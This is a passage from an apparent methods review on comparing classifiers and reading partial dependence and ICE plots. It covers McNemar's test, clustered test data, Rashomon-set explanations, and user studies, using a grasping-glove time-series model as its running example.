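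*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) warns against mistaking the table used in McNemar's test for an ordinary confusion matrix. Both can have two rows and two columns, but McNemar's table compares one model's successes with another's. *Boxer* (2020), a tool for comparing classifiers, adds this comparison to a grid of confusion matrices. It shows how many cases each pair of classifiers agreed on, with separate counts for correct and incorrect predictions. Subtracting the number both got right from each model's total correct gives the fixes (cases only the newer model got right) and the breaks (cases only the older model got right).

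An analyst who searches many classes and window lengths for striking changes will find some by chance. A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of comparisons. With eight classes, the p-value for the dice becomes 0.004, which is still convincing, while the most favourable value for the plank becomes 0.25. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and also concluded that rankings need pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. McNemar's test also treats the two trained models as fixed, so a small p-value does not mean that retraining them would reproduce the difference.

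### Several reaches by the same person

Wilson's formula and McNemar's test both assume independent cases. The 367 test reaches in the third experiment came from 29 people, about 13 each, and somebody with an unusual grip may be hard to classify every time. If m is the number of reaches per person and ρ is the correlation between successes by the same person, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of about

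1 + (m − 1)·ρ

With m = 13 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.2, so the interval for overall accuracy should be about 50% wider. The effect on a single class is smaller because each person contributes only one or two test reaches per class. If 23 people supplied two reaches each and ρ were 0.3, the interval for that class would be 14% wider. The study does not report ρ, but an analyst could estimate it from the individual predictions.

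The correction can be much larger. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites work in which allowing for repeated answers to the same question more than tripled the standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered data, including one for two models tested on the same cases. Resampling whole clusters is another standard remedy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses it. For the grasping data, this means drawing 29 people at random with replacement, keeping all of each person's reaches, recomputing the accuracy, and repeating the process many times. With so few people, the interval may still be too narrow. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered data, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

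Wider intervals do not help when the people tested also appear in the training data, because the measured accuracy is then too high for new users, as the grasping study's own test on unseen people showed. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* illustrates why with four imaginary people who each walk at a constant speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If ten recordings of each person are split at random, a classifier can learn which speed belongs to whom and get 100% right. The confusion matrix would then have a perfect diagonal, but the classifier would be using walking speed only to recognise the individuals. Its accuracy on a person it has never seen is about 50%. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reports the same kind of inflation in real heart recordings.

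### When some reaches have already ended

In the third grasping experiment, hands began arriving at their objects after step 360. The finished reaches stay in the test set, stretched to fill the window, so the confusion matrix for step 640 combines predictions about unfinished movements with recognition of finished ones.

Suppose 60 of 100 test reaches have ended by step 640, and the model classifies 57 of them correctly. It also classifies 28 of the 40 unfinished reaches correctly. The matrix then shows 85% accuracy, but accuracy on the unfinished reaches is only 70%. The clear improvement for the dice between steps 360 and 640 may therefore come partly from reaches that had already ended, which would make the improvement less useful to a system that has to answer early.

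Stretching also makes a movement look slower. A 600-step reach stretched to 1,378 steps appears to move at less than half its original speed, which affects a forest that uses slopes. This distortion could cause some of the errors at long windows.

When the user points at a window length, XMTC shows how many test reaches were shorter than that window, but only as a total for all classes. If people take longer to reach for small dice than for boxes, the dice row will contain more unfinished reaches than the box row, and comparing the two will be misleading. Separate matrices for finished and unfinished reaches would show this difference. Deleting the finished reaches would leave a sample of slow reaches that changes from window to window. For a system that must answer by contact, it is better to keep every reach and use the last prediction made before it ended.

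### Following confusions across models

XMTC displays one confusion matrix at a time, so the user has to remember one while looking at the next. *ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) puts the whole sequence into a single matrix. Each off-diagonal cell plots how often one class was mistaken for another at successive steps of training, with a line or coloured strip for each model. The horizontal axis is training time, but it could be window length instead, because the tool needs only true and predicted classes. The cell for cups mistaken for bottles would then show the window length at which that confusion fades.

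Hinterreiter and colleagues evaluated the tool in a case study with machine learning researchers, who were comparing strategies for choosing which handwritten digits a person should label next. After 50 labels, two of the strategies had similar accuracies, just under 60% and 55%, but confusion between 9 and 4 had developed very differently under each. The researchers took this as support for their view that the strategies have complementary strengths. They also linked a temporary fall in accuracy under a third strategy to confusions among 0, 4 and 9. Hinterreiter and colleagues note that only repeating the experiment would show whether those digits were the cause.

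An image classifier confused cars and trucks about twice as often on a new test set as on the original one, and the difference persisted throughout training. This persistence does not rule out sampling error, because the classifier was tested on the same images at every step, and an unlucky selection of images would affect every measurement. A larger test set would reduce this error, but more measurements on the same images would not.

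Hinterreiter and colleagues found that the display works well for up to about 15 classes and remains usable at 20. It doesn't show individual cases, which their collaborators wanted to see next. The evaluation did not measure whether people reach more accurate conclusions with the tool than without it. Two other tools have had small tests of this kind. Users of *MLMC* (2025), which compares several classifiers without confusion matrices, answered questions faster and more consistently than with spreadsheets of matrices, although one experienced participant got every answer right from the spreadsheets. Twelve graduate students performed well with *MultiCaM-Vis* (2023), which lets users explore confusions among many classes but did not yet have a view for comparing models.

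*Towards Visual Debugging for Multi-Target Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Cakmak and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to connecting confusions with features. Its tool draws a representative series, or a summary such as its frequencies, inside each cell of the matrix. Clicking on a cell plots the misclassified recordings over bands that show the usual range of values for the true and predicted classes. The user can then see in which channels and at what times the recordings look more like the wrong class.

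They tried this on 20 million time points from an industrial machine with six channels. In one group of misclassified recordings, the first channel was constant, which suggested a failed sensor, and an expert confirmed the failure. They reported a single usage scenario and left a user study for later. The display compares recordings with each other, so it shows what is unusual about the data, not what the classifier used. To check whether the failed sensor caused the errors, the expert could replace its channel with one from a normal recording and run the classifier again.

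## Comparing curves across model variants

A feature's PD curve can differ between two models for the same task because the models use the feature differently, because the analyst averaged over different cases, or because training involves chance. Sabbagh Gol and colleagues concluded that their 360-step and 1,378-step models use the small cube on the left (l_dice) differently, because its curves for the middle and ring fingers changed between the two.

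### What changes with the window length

A longer window covers more of the movement, so the forest can use late finger positions that a shorter window leaves out. Analysts are usually interested in this change, but lengthening the window also causes several others.

One factor in comparing the curves is the number of complete series. In the third grasping experiment, every reach ended after step 360 and by step 1,378. Both models trained on the same roughly 1,467 reaches, but the longer model received almost all of them stretched, which makes the movements look slower.

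The channels also take different values at different steps. Fingers spread during the reach and close on the object at the end, so a gap that is typical at step 360 may be rare at step 1,378. The second model's curve would then be extrapolating at a value where the first model's curve is based on data. Each PD curve also averages predictions over the observed values of the other channels. If features interact, a different mix of those values can change the curve's slope even when the model is the same.

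The random seed also adds variation, because DrCIF draws new intervals for every forest. It draws more for longer series, and Middlehurst and colleagues' formula gives 69 intervals per tree for a series of 360 steps and 126 for one of 1,378.

Longer windows also tend to make a model more confident. Suppose the short-window model computes log-odds of 2·x₁ − 1 for a class and the long-window model computes 6·x₁ − 3. Both favour the class whenever x₁ is above 0.5, so they classify every case identically. But as x₁ goes from 0 to 1, the first model's PD curve rises from 0.27 to 0.73 and the second's from 0.05 to 0.95. The second curve is steeper even though both models use the same feature and the same threshold. Greater confidence alone probably doesn't explain the dice curves, since it should have steepened all of them, and those for the index and little fingers hardly changed.

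### Equally accurate models with different curves

Models that perform equally well can use the features differently. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set for a task contains all the models whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's.

Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, built an example with four models. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome was sin((3·x₁ + x₂)/5) plus random noise. A third feature, x₃, had no influence, but every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. On separate test data, each model explained 72.9% of the variation in the outcome. Their PD curves looked like this:

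| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Rises in a straight line | Rises less than a third as steeply | Falls slightly |
| Decision tree | Rises, level at both ends | Flat | Flat |
| Random forest | Rises | Rises about half as much | Rises about half as much |
| Neural network | Rises | Rises about as much | Changes direction |

Only the tree's curve for x₃ is flat, as it should be, but its curve for x₂ is flat too. The 95% intervals from refitting hardly overlapped, so the differences are not due to the choice of training sample.

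Biecek and colleagues adjusted the seeds and settings until the four scores matched. The example therefore shows that equally accurate models can disagree in this way, but not how often they do. The noise, with a standard deviation of 1/3, accounts for nearly 90% of each model's squared error, so accuracy could hardly be used to tell the models apart.

### Averaging over the near-best models

Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, looked for the same effect in 35 real data sets. For each one, an automated tool trained up to about 20 models that predict a number, within a time limit of six minutes. The Rashomon set consisted of the models whose error was at most 5% above the lowest. With M models in the set, Cavus and colleagues plotted the average of their PD curves:

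average curve(v) = (1/M) · [ PD₁(v) + PD₂(v) + … + PD_M(v) ]

To draw a band around it, they picked M models at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and averaged their curves. They repeated this many times and kept the middle 95% of the averages at each feature value. Their coverage rate is the share of feature values at which the best model's curve lies inside the band.

In six data sets, no other model came within 5% of the best. Coverage was below 70% in 15 of the other 29, including 11 where it was below 50%. It tended to be lower where a larger share of the trained models came within 5% of the best (rank correlation −0.53, 95% interval −0.75 to −0.19). Cavus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of explanations in a large set of models.

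Some of the correlation, however, comes from how they built the band. It shows the uncertainty of the average, which shrinks as the number of models grows. If the individual curves from M models have a standard deviation of s at some feature value, the band extends about 1.96·s/√M on either side of the average. With 13 models that is 0.54·s, so if the spread is roughly normal, only about 41% of the individual curves would lie inside the band. With 21 models, about 33% would. Coverage would therefore fall as models were added, even if they disagreed no more than before.

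Small sets have the opposite problem. With two models, a quarter of the random draws contain only the first model and a quarter contain only the second, so the band runs from one curve to the other and must include the best model. With three models, each one fills the whole draw 3.7% of the time, which is still more than the 2.5% cut off at either end. With four or more, the share is at most 0.4%, and the band no longer reaches the outermost curves. On seven data sets where only two or three models tied, coverage was between 0.96 and 1, but it would have been that high however much the models differed.

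One of the paper's worked examples looks at temperature as a predictor of the area burnt by forest fires. The best model's curve was inside the band for 30% of the temperature range. Cavus and colleagues suggest that this model may be overconfident or out of line with the others. But 21 of the 22 models tied on these data, so a typical model in the set would also get about 30%. The shapes of the curves are better evidence of a difference, because the average curve rises with temperature while the best model's curve falls slightly.

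To see how much the models disagree, an analyst can draw each model's curve as a thin line or mark the range that contains 95% of the curves. With 13 models and a standard deviation of 0.05, that range would extend about 0.10 to either side of the average, compared with 0.03 for the band. Individual lines also show when the average matches none of the models, as when half the curves rise, half fall and the average is flat.

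Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, pick out the models that disagree most. Their algorithm starts with the best model and repeatedly adds the one whose PD curves differ most from those of the models already chosen. They consider three measures of difference:

- the distance between the curves, which is the square root of the squared gap added up over the feature's range
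- the same distance computed from the slopes, which ignores a constant difference in height
- the Profile Disparity Index, which is the share of the range over which the slopes differ in sign

If one curve rises over the whole range from 0 to 1 and the other rises until 0.7 and then falls, the index is 0.3. The index ignores steepness, so slopes of 0.01 and 1 count as full agreement. A forest's curve also consists of many small steps up and down, so two nearly flat curves can get a high index by chance. Using the index together with one of the distances is safer.

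Disagreement between curves can also help a developer choose what to test next. Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Position* that developers should use explanations to question their models, and list the study of several good models as one of the field's open challenges.

### The choice of models behind an average

An average over models also depends on which models someone trained. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) demonstrated this with 10,000 classifiers that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. They are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features to get log-odds. Bensmail trained them on 100 random splits of the data, using 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) for each split. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different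 genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models, but in none of the splits for weakly regularised models.

Researchers often try a grid of settings, average the resulting explanations and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 350 researchers who did this with grids centred at different regularisation strengths. The centre of a researcher's grid largely determined which single model the reported list resembled most (rank correlation 0.92). Two grids had nearly the same average accuracy, but twelve genes typical of weak regularisation appeared in none of the 50 lists from one grid and in roughly 40% to 100% of those from the other.

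With a conventional grid, the reported list shared an average of 41 of its 50 genes with the closest fitted model. However, 43 of 50 simulated researchers reported a list that combined the genes of strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any model they had trained. These lists therefore did not describe any model whose accuracy anyone had measured.

Bensmail used SHAP and another attribution method, LIME, instead of PD curves. But in a logistic regression, a gene's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the distance of its activity from a reference level. The weight is also the slope of the gene's PD curve in log-odds, so the PD curves of these models must have changed with the regularisation too. The averaged PD curve in Cavus and colleagues' study has the same weakness. If a tool trains fifteen versions of boosted trees and one linear model, the average almost entirely reflects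 the boosted trees.

### Refitting one algorithm 100 times

*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (Cavus, Biecek and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "Rashomon" for refits of a single algorithm. The study analysed short questionnaires that 34,646 adults in Brazil filled in online between 2020 and 2024. Cavus and colleagues drew 100 random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and trained a random forest on each, using the same settings and no accuracy threshold. They then plotted the average PD curve with the middle 95% of the individual curves. Unlike the band in the study of 35 data sets, this one shows the spread between models, but it leaves out disagreement between algorithms because every model is a random forest.

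The predicted probability of a high anxiety or depression score peaked among people who answered between 1 and 3 a.m. and was slightly higher at weekends. The age curve for anxiety was fairly level until about 50 and then declined, while the curve for depression declined from early adulthood. People with the most education had lower predicted risk at every hour.

Cavus and colleagues suggest that the time of day may affect how people answer. But the questionnaire covers the past two weeks, so it is also plausible that people who sleep badly are more likely to be online at 2 a.m. Refitting the model a hundred times can't distinguish between these explanations, because every forest was trained on data from the same respondents.

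Each education group's curve averages over the people in that group, so part of the gap between the curves may come from other differences between the groups, such as age. Computing both curves on the same people, changing only the education value, would remove this part of the gap.

### Models that update with every case

Some systems update one model continuously instead of training separate variants. For such systems, Muschalik and colleagues proposed a running average of ICE curves that gives a weight of α·(1 − α)ᵏ to the curve from k updates ago. Because the average starts at zero, they divide it by 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ after t updates. Without this correction, a model that always predicts 0.6 would appear to predict 0.39 after ten updates with α = 0.1.

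A smaller smoothing parameter α makes the curve less noisy but slower to reflect changes. Muschalik and colleagues prove that the curve's variance is at most proportional to α if neither the model nor the data change. If the cases are independent, the usual formula for running averages gives a variance of α/(2 − α) times that of the ICE curves, the same as for an ordinary PD curve over (2 − α)/α cases.

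| α | Equivalent number of cases | Updates until old curves have less than 5% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 2,995 |

If the relation between a feature and the class changes, the model has to learn the new relation before its ICE curves change. The delay in the last column is in addition to the time this learning takes.

If only the inputs change, the plotted range may move while the model stays the same. Muschalik and colleagues average the grid positions and the predictions in the same way, which is accurate only if the model is close to a straight line over the range the grid point moves through. Suppose a model computes x² and a grid point has moved from 0.2 to 0.8, with half the weight still on the old position. The plot shows the point (0.5, 0.34), but the model's prediction at 0.5 is 0.25. The distortion disappears once the old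 position has lost its weight. A shift in another feature can also change the curve, and permanently, if that feature interacts with the plotted one, even though the model is unchanged.

They tried the method on a well-known stream of electricity-market records, using a small forest and α = 0.001. To detect changes automatically, they reduced each curve to one number, its variation around its own mean, and ran a standard change detector on it. The curve for one price was flat for about 22,000 records, then U-shaped, and later closer to a straight line. It was flat at first because the recorded price had always been zero, so the model could not have learned from it. Without a list of the market's true changes, the experiment can't show how many alerts were late or false.

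In an artificial stream, they reversed the direction of two features' effects after 20,000 cases. The PD curve went from rising to falling, while a running importance score changed but could not show the reversal. They shifted the features' ranges at the same moment, so this experiment doesn't test whether an analyst could tell the two kinds of drift apart. In a third test, with a fixed model of California house prices, the running average nearly matched the ordinary PD curve.

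### Curves that the training imposes

All of this assumes that a PD curve shows what the model learned from data. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, instead train a network to have a PD curve of a chosen shape. The network minimises

(1 − λ) · (mean squared prediction error) + λ · (mean squared gap between its PD curve and the required curve)

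where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strictly the requirement applies. The user can specify the required curve completely or give only its shape and let the training estimate the rest.

In one test, Claes and colleagues trained networks to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. Engineers expect strength to grow with the logarithm of age, so the researchers required the predictions to follow a logarithmic curve. This reduced the prediction error with 25 to 100 training samples, and the reduction was largest with the fewest samples. They also trained networks only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on older concrete. Ordinary networks did badly, but networks required to follow the logarithmic curve at evenly spaced ages, including ages beyond 15 days, did nearly as well as networks trained on all ages.

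The constraint improved the predictions, but it also forced the PD curve to be logarithmic beyond 15 days, so the curve's shape there can't show that old concrete behaves this way. The evidence for that is the lower error on samples older than 15 days. The curve's steepness still depends on the data, because training estimated it from the younger samples.

The requirement also applies only to the average, so a network required to have a flat curve for a feature could still use that feature through interactions. Before comparing two variants, an analyst should check whether they were trained this way, because two models trained to have the same curve will show the same curve regardless of the data. The method needs a model that gradient descent can train, so it does not apply directly to a forest like DrCIF.

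### A procedure for comparing two variants

To find out whether two variants respond differently to a feature, an analyst can remove the other sources of difference or measure them:

1. Choose one grid of feature values for both variants, and limit it to values that are common in the data of both.
2. Use the same background cases and the same rule for altering the feature. For two window lengths, cut the same reaches to each length.
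3. Train each variant m times with different random seeds and compute a PD curve for each model.
4. Centre each curve by subtracting its mean over the grid, so that only shapes are compared.
5. Average the curves within each variant, subtract one average from the other, and draw a band of ± t·√(s₁²/m + s₂²/m) around the difference, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between seeds.

For ten seeds per variant, t is about 2.1. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.02 for both variants, the band extends 0.019 to either side. Invented curves for one finger might look like this:

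| Feature value | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Difference | Outside the band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 | No |
| 0.6 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 | Yes |
| 0.7 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 | Yes |

The second variant responds more steeply, but this compares only one model per variant. Two seeds of the same variant could easily differ by 0.055, so only the first row would stand out, and only barely.

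An analyst can estimate how much a forest's PD curve would vary between seeds without training another forest. Each tree has its own PD curve, and the forest's curve is their mean. Because the random draws for each tree are independent, the standard deviation between the trees' curves, divided by √200, estimates the variation between seeds for a 200-tree forest. For example, a standard deviation of 0.15 between trees gives an estimate of 0.011. For neural networks and boosted trees, the analyst has to retrain with different seeds, and the amount of variation differs between algorithms. When Bensmail changed only the seed, boosted trees largely produced the same explanation, whereas a minority of neural networks produced one with the opposite direction.

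Retraining with different seeds does not show how much the difference curve depends on the choice of training cases. To measure this, the analyst can draw a random sample of people, train both variants on their reaches, compute the difference curve, and repeat with new samples. If both variants use the same people in each round, an unusual participant affects both curves, and part of the effect cancels in the difference. The refits share some data, so the interval needs a correction like the one Molnar and colleagues use.

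The number of comparisons is also a problem. Eight classes, twelve channels and 50 grid values make 4,800 differences, of which about 240 would fall outside a 95% band by chance. Testing whole curves reduces the number of comparisons to 96, one for each class and channel. For each test, the analyst computes the distance between the two average curves, then repeatedly shuffles the 20 models into two random groups of ten and recomputes the distance. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, seed variation is an unlikely explanation. Because 96 tests can still produce false positives, it helps to name the channels of interest in advance.

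### Returning to the dice

For l_dice, the relevant channels are tmax and trax, the height differences between the thumb and the middle and ring fingers. The comparison should be between the 360-step and 640-step models, because correct predictions rose from 34 of 46 to all 46. The 640-step and 1,378-step models serve as a control, because both got every dice reach right. If the tmax and trax curves change just as much in the control, the change is not specific to the improvement.

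For background cases, the analyst can use the reaches still under way at step 640, cut to 360 steps for one model and 640 for the other. These need no stretching, but the result describes only the slower reaches. She can vary a channel by shifting it up or down by the same amounts in both models, which preserves the recorded movement. In the 640-step model, she can also shift only steps 1 to 360 or only steps 361 to 640, with a gradual transition around step 361 to avoid an artificial jump. As with the confidence curves, this helps to separate the effect of new movement from that of a new model.

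Even a clear difference between the curves would not show that tmax and trax caused the higher accuracy. To test that, the researchers could hold both channels at their step-360 values for the remaining 280 steps, in both the training and test reaches, and retrain the 640-step model. If the model still recognised nearly all the dice, the improvement would not require the later movement of the middle and ring fingers. If accuracy fell back towards 34 out of 46, that movement would contain information that the other channels could not replace.

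## How people read and use these plots

An analyst can compute a PD curve correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Few studies have measured how often this happens. Most of them used ICE plots or other plots related to the PD plot, and some collected mainly opinions about a tool.

### Lay readers and ICE plots

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested 316 people online, most of whom knew little about AI. The participants saw explanations of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Half saw ICE plots and the other half saw feature importance charts. After studying two sample applicants, each person answered ten questions about two new ones.

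The ICE plots contained the answers to four of the questions, such as whether a higher value of one feature would raise the applicant's score. They did not contain the answers to the other six, such as which two features affected the score most, or whether the same change would help other applicants. Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation".

The 54 people who had only the ICE plots and a short note about them answered 40.1% of the questions correctly, while someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%. They recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable questions, which implies that they got about 76% of the answerable ones right. The 76% is approximate because the paper's totals for the importance charts do not quite match their components.

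The scoring is debatable for the questions about impact. A set of ICE curves does answer them if "impact" means how far the prediction moves when a feature changes. But Xuan and colleagues mean how much a feature contributes to the applicant's existing score, which the curves don't show. The scoring is clearer for the questions about other applicants, because one person's curve can't show how the model treats other people.

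In separate interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning, all nine ranked the features by the shape of their ICE curves. One reasoned that on-time payment "has the steepest curve" and so mattered most. All nine also assumed that one applicant's slopes applied to other applicants. An engineer who draws ICE curves for one misclassified cup could make the same mistake about cups in general.

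The interviewees also added up the effects of several curves to predict what would happen if an applicant changed several things at once. Xuan and colleagues classify this as a question that people can answer with ICE plots, but adding up separate curves gives the right result only if the features do not interact.

Seeing more displays did not reliably correct these mistakes, which is a concern for software like XMTC. The interviewees next saw the ICE plots beside an importance chart and a list of the smallest changes that would raise the score. One person, who had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw a similar ranking in the importance chart and took it as confirmation that the curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the importance chart and kept using the ICE plots for everything.

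In the online test, a chatbot that explained what an ICE plot can't show raised recognition of unanswerable questions from 16.4% to 34.3%. When the chatbot also supplied an explanation that answered the person's question, recognition reached 60.6%. Participants took the test without the chatbot, so they had learned something about the plots. Scores on the answerable questions also rose by 13.4 percentage points with the chatbot that supplied both explanations, so people were not simply choosing "cannot tell" more often.

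The groups' ratings of how easy the plots were to understand did not differ significantly, but one group recognised nearly four times as many unanswerable questions as another. Ratings alone would not have shown this difference.

Readers' confidence can also be misleading. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested 200 people on four kinds of explanation other than PD and ICE plots. People drew the most unsupported conclusions from the kinds they understood best. Those who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

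### Readers with machine learning experience

An engineer who uses XMTC knows more about classifiers than these participants did, but there is less evidence about readers with that knowledge. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes a study of 25 people, 13 of whom described themselves as advanced or expert. They answered questions about how the time of day affected a model's predictions of bike rentals, an effect that differs between working days and days off.

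One display drew a separate curve for each kind of day. These curves resemble the regional PD curves that REPID produces, but they are the model itself rather than a summary of it. The other display combined one main curve with heatmaps for pairs of features.

| Correct answers | Separate curves | Main curve and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals? | 40% | 12% |
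| The other question | 68% | 56% |
| Both questions | 54% | 34% |
| Both questions, 13 advanced or expert readers | 65% | 31% |

The 25 readers answered two questions with each type of plot and got 27 of 50 answers right with the separate curves and 17 with the heatmaps. Based on the percentages, the 12 less experienced readers got 10 of 24 right with the separate curves and 9 with the heatmaps, so nearly all of the advantage came from the experienced readers. Everyone used the separate curves first, after five practice questions on similar curves, which may have affected the comparison.

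Participants also rated the separate curves as easier to use and felt more confident with them, but still got nearly half of the answers wrong. The study did not include an ordinary PD plot, so it doesn't show how much readers miss when a single curve averages over working days and days off.

Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) observed five people with extensive machine learning experience using *FINCH*, a tool for exploring interactions between features. The tool first shows a curve for all cases, such as predicted bike rentals by hour. The user then adds features one at a time, and the tool redraws the curve using only recorded cases that resemble the chosen case on those features, such as those from winter weekends. After a guided tutorial, the participants explored a model of diabetes risk on their own while thinking aloud.

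All five participants quickly understood the curve for a single subset of cases. One at first mistook the shaded band around the curve for the model's uncertainty about its prediction. The band shows how much the predictions vary among cases with a given feature value. Readers of PD plots can easily make the same mistake, since a band may represent differences between cases, random seeds, training samples or algorithms.

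The participants had the most trouble with a view that separates a new feature's own effect from its interaction with the features already chosen. All five struggled with it, though three eventually felt they understood it. The participants still gave the tool 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, a score Kleinau and colleagues describe as excellent. The study had no comparison group, and one participant had helped define the tool's requirements.

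FINCH's curves could also mislead people who are used to PD plots. The two look similar, but FINCH averages predictions for recorded cases, as an M-plot does, so its curves include the effects of everything that varies with the plotted feature. In a Titanic survival example, the curve for first class partly reflects other advantages first-class passengers had. The reported results do not cover whether participants took this into account.

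### Interactive tools in use

Prospector, presented in *Interacting with Predictions* (Perer, 2016), is one of several other tools that let users change a feature and see how the prediction changes. It combines interactive PD plots with close inspection of single cases. In the evaluation, a team of data scientists used it while improving models that detect the onset of diabetes from health records. This shows that professionals found a use for the tool, but the team might have made the same improvements without it, and this kind of case study doesn't measure how often they misread a curve.

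The PD plots in Wexler and colleagues' What-If Tool mark the case's actual feature value and the classification threshold, and they can show the curves of two models together. An engineer comparing two window lengths would not have to remember one curve while looking at the other, though the plot would not show why the curves differ.

*VINE* (2019) presents a method that groups ICE curves of similar shape, and evaluates it by how much information its plots contain. The paper does not test whether the method is useful to data scientists, and leaves that for future work. A plot can contain all the information a reader needs and still be hard to read, as the heatmaps of bike rentals were.

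*DETOXER* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that comes closer to the confidence curve. The tool helps users find errors in models that recognise activities in videos. It draws a heatmap of the model's confidence in each label for every second, directly below the video's progress bar. Several activities can happen at once, so confidence in one label can rise without lowering the others, unlike in a glove system that chooses between cup and bottle. The user can also check a label by looking at the video, which is much easier than checking it against twelve lines of finger positions.

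Das Antar (2024) reports that 14 machine learning experts investigated two models that make a sequence of decisions, using a new toolbox called VIME and a baseline toolbox. VIME made it easier to identify and explain wrong decisions. Because the study compared whole toolboxes, it doesn't show which display helped.

### Model explanations in published research

Researchers also misinterpret explanations in published papers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. In 42.5% of them, researchers treated an explanation of a model as a finding about the world. For example, Park and Kim used SHAP scores to indicate which smartphone features customers prefer.

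The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. Wang and colleagues classified the papers by hand and with a language model, then resolved the disagreements. They did not audit the use of PD plots, so these percentages don't measure how often authors misuse those plots. The review also doesn't show whether authors misunderstood the method or just worded their conclusions carelessly.

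Treating an explanation as a finding would matter less if explanations usually matched reality. To test this, Wang and colleagues generated 81 artificial data sets with known rules, each with 5,000 cases. They varied the number of features, the strength of the correlations between them, and the number of curved effects and interactions. For each data set they searched several families of algorithms for the best model and compared its SHAP and LIME scores with the truth in two ways:

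- **Direction:** when a feature's value changes, does its score move the same way as the true outcome? A result of 1 means always, and 0.5 is what a coin toss would give.
- **Strength:** does the ranking of features by importance match the true ranking? The measure is a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

SHAP and LIME both matched the truth well on average, and SHAP was better at recovering direction. But results were much worse on some data sets, and in the worst cases SHAP's result for strength and LIME's result for direction fell to about 0.5. Correlation between features was the main data property associated with poor matches. More accurate models tended to have better explanations, but high accuracy did not guarantee a good match.

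Researchers working with real data don't know the true rule, so they can't check a feature ranking against it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a sign that a ranking might be wrong. For each data set, they took ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another and measured how similarly SHAP ranked the features across them. In one data set, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. Data sets where the models' rankings agreed more also tended to have rankings closer to the truth (correlation 0.79). Agreement between the models' predictions had almost no correlation with how close the rankings were to the truth (0.09).

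The warning sign worked less well for direction, where the correlation was only 0.33. It is therefore less useful for checking whether a higher feature value makes a class more likely, which is the usual reason for drawing a PD curve. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

### Advice to practitioners

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give similar advice to clinical researchers and do cover PD and ICE plots. They advise against PD plots when features are highly correlated, when interactions are strong, when the data set is small or when the question is causal. They would therefore advise against PD plots for the grasping data, because its features are highly correlated.

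Grömping and others suggest adding individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves or stratified partial dependence plots. Some also advise interpreting the curves only within the range of the observed data. ICE plots become unreadable with too many cases, and differences between the curves may come from noise or overfitting.

This advice agrees with the mathematics and the simulations, but it is not always easy to follow. Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrate PD plots with a forest that predicts heart disease. Two of the three features they plot, ST slope and "oldpeak", describe the same segment of an electrocardiogram during exercise, so these two probably vary together. The researchers warn readers not to draw clinical conclusions from the example, which has no separate test data.

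Padmanabhan and colleagues also recommend combining several methods, because agreement between them increases confidence that the model consistently relies on a feature. This is sensible if the methods measure the same thing. Otherwise, readers can use one method to confirm a misreading of another, as the interviewee did with an importance chart and ICE curves.

Written warnings may not be enough either. In the credit card test, readers who could ask a chatbot about the limits of ICE plots still failed to recognise almost two-thirds of the questions the plots could not answer, unless the chatbot also gave them a suitable alternative explanation. An analyst who warns colleagues that a PD curve does not measure importance could therefore also show them how much accuracy the model loses when it is retrained without the feature.

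### Testing the three displays together

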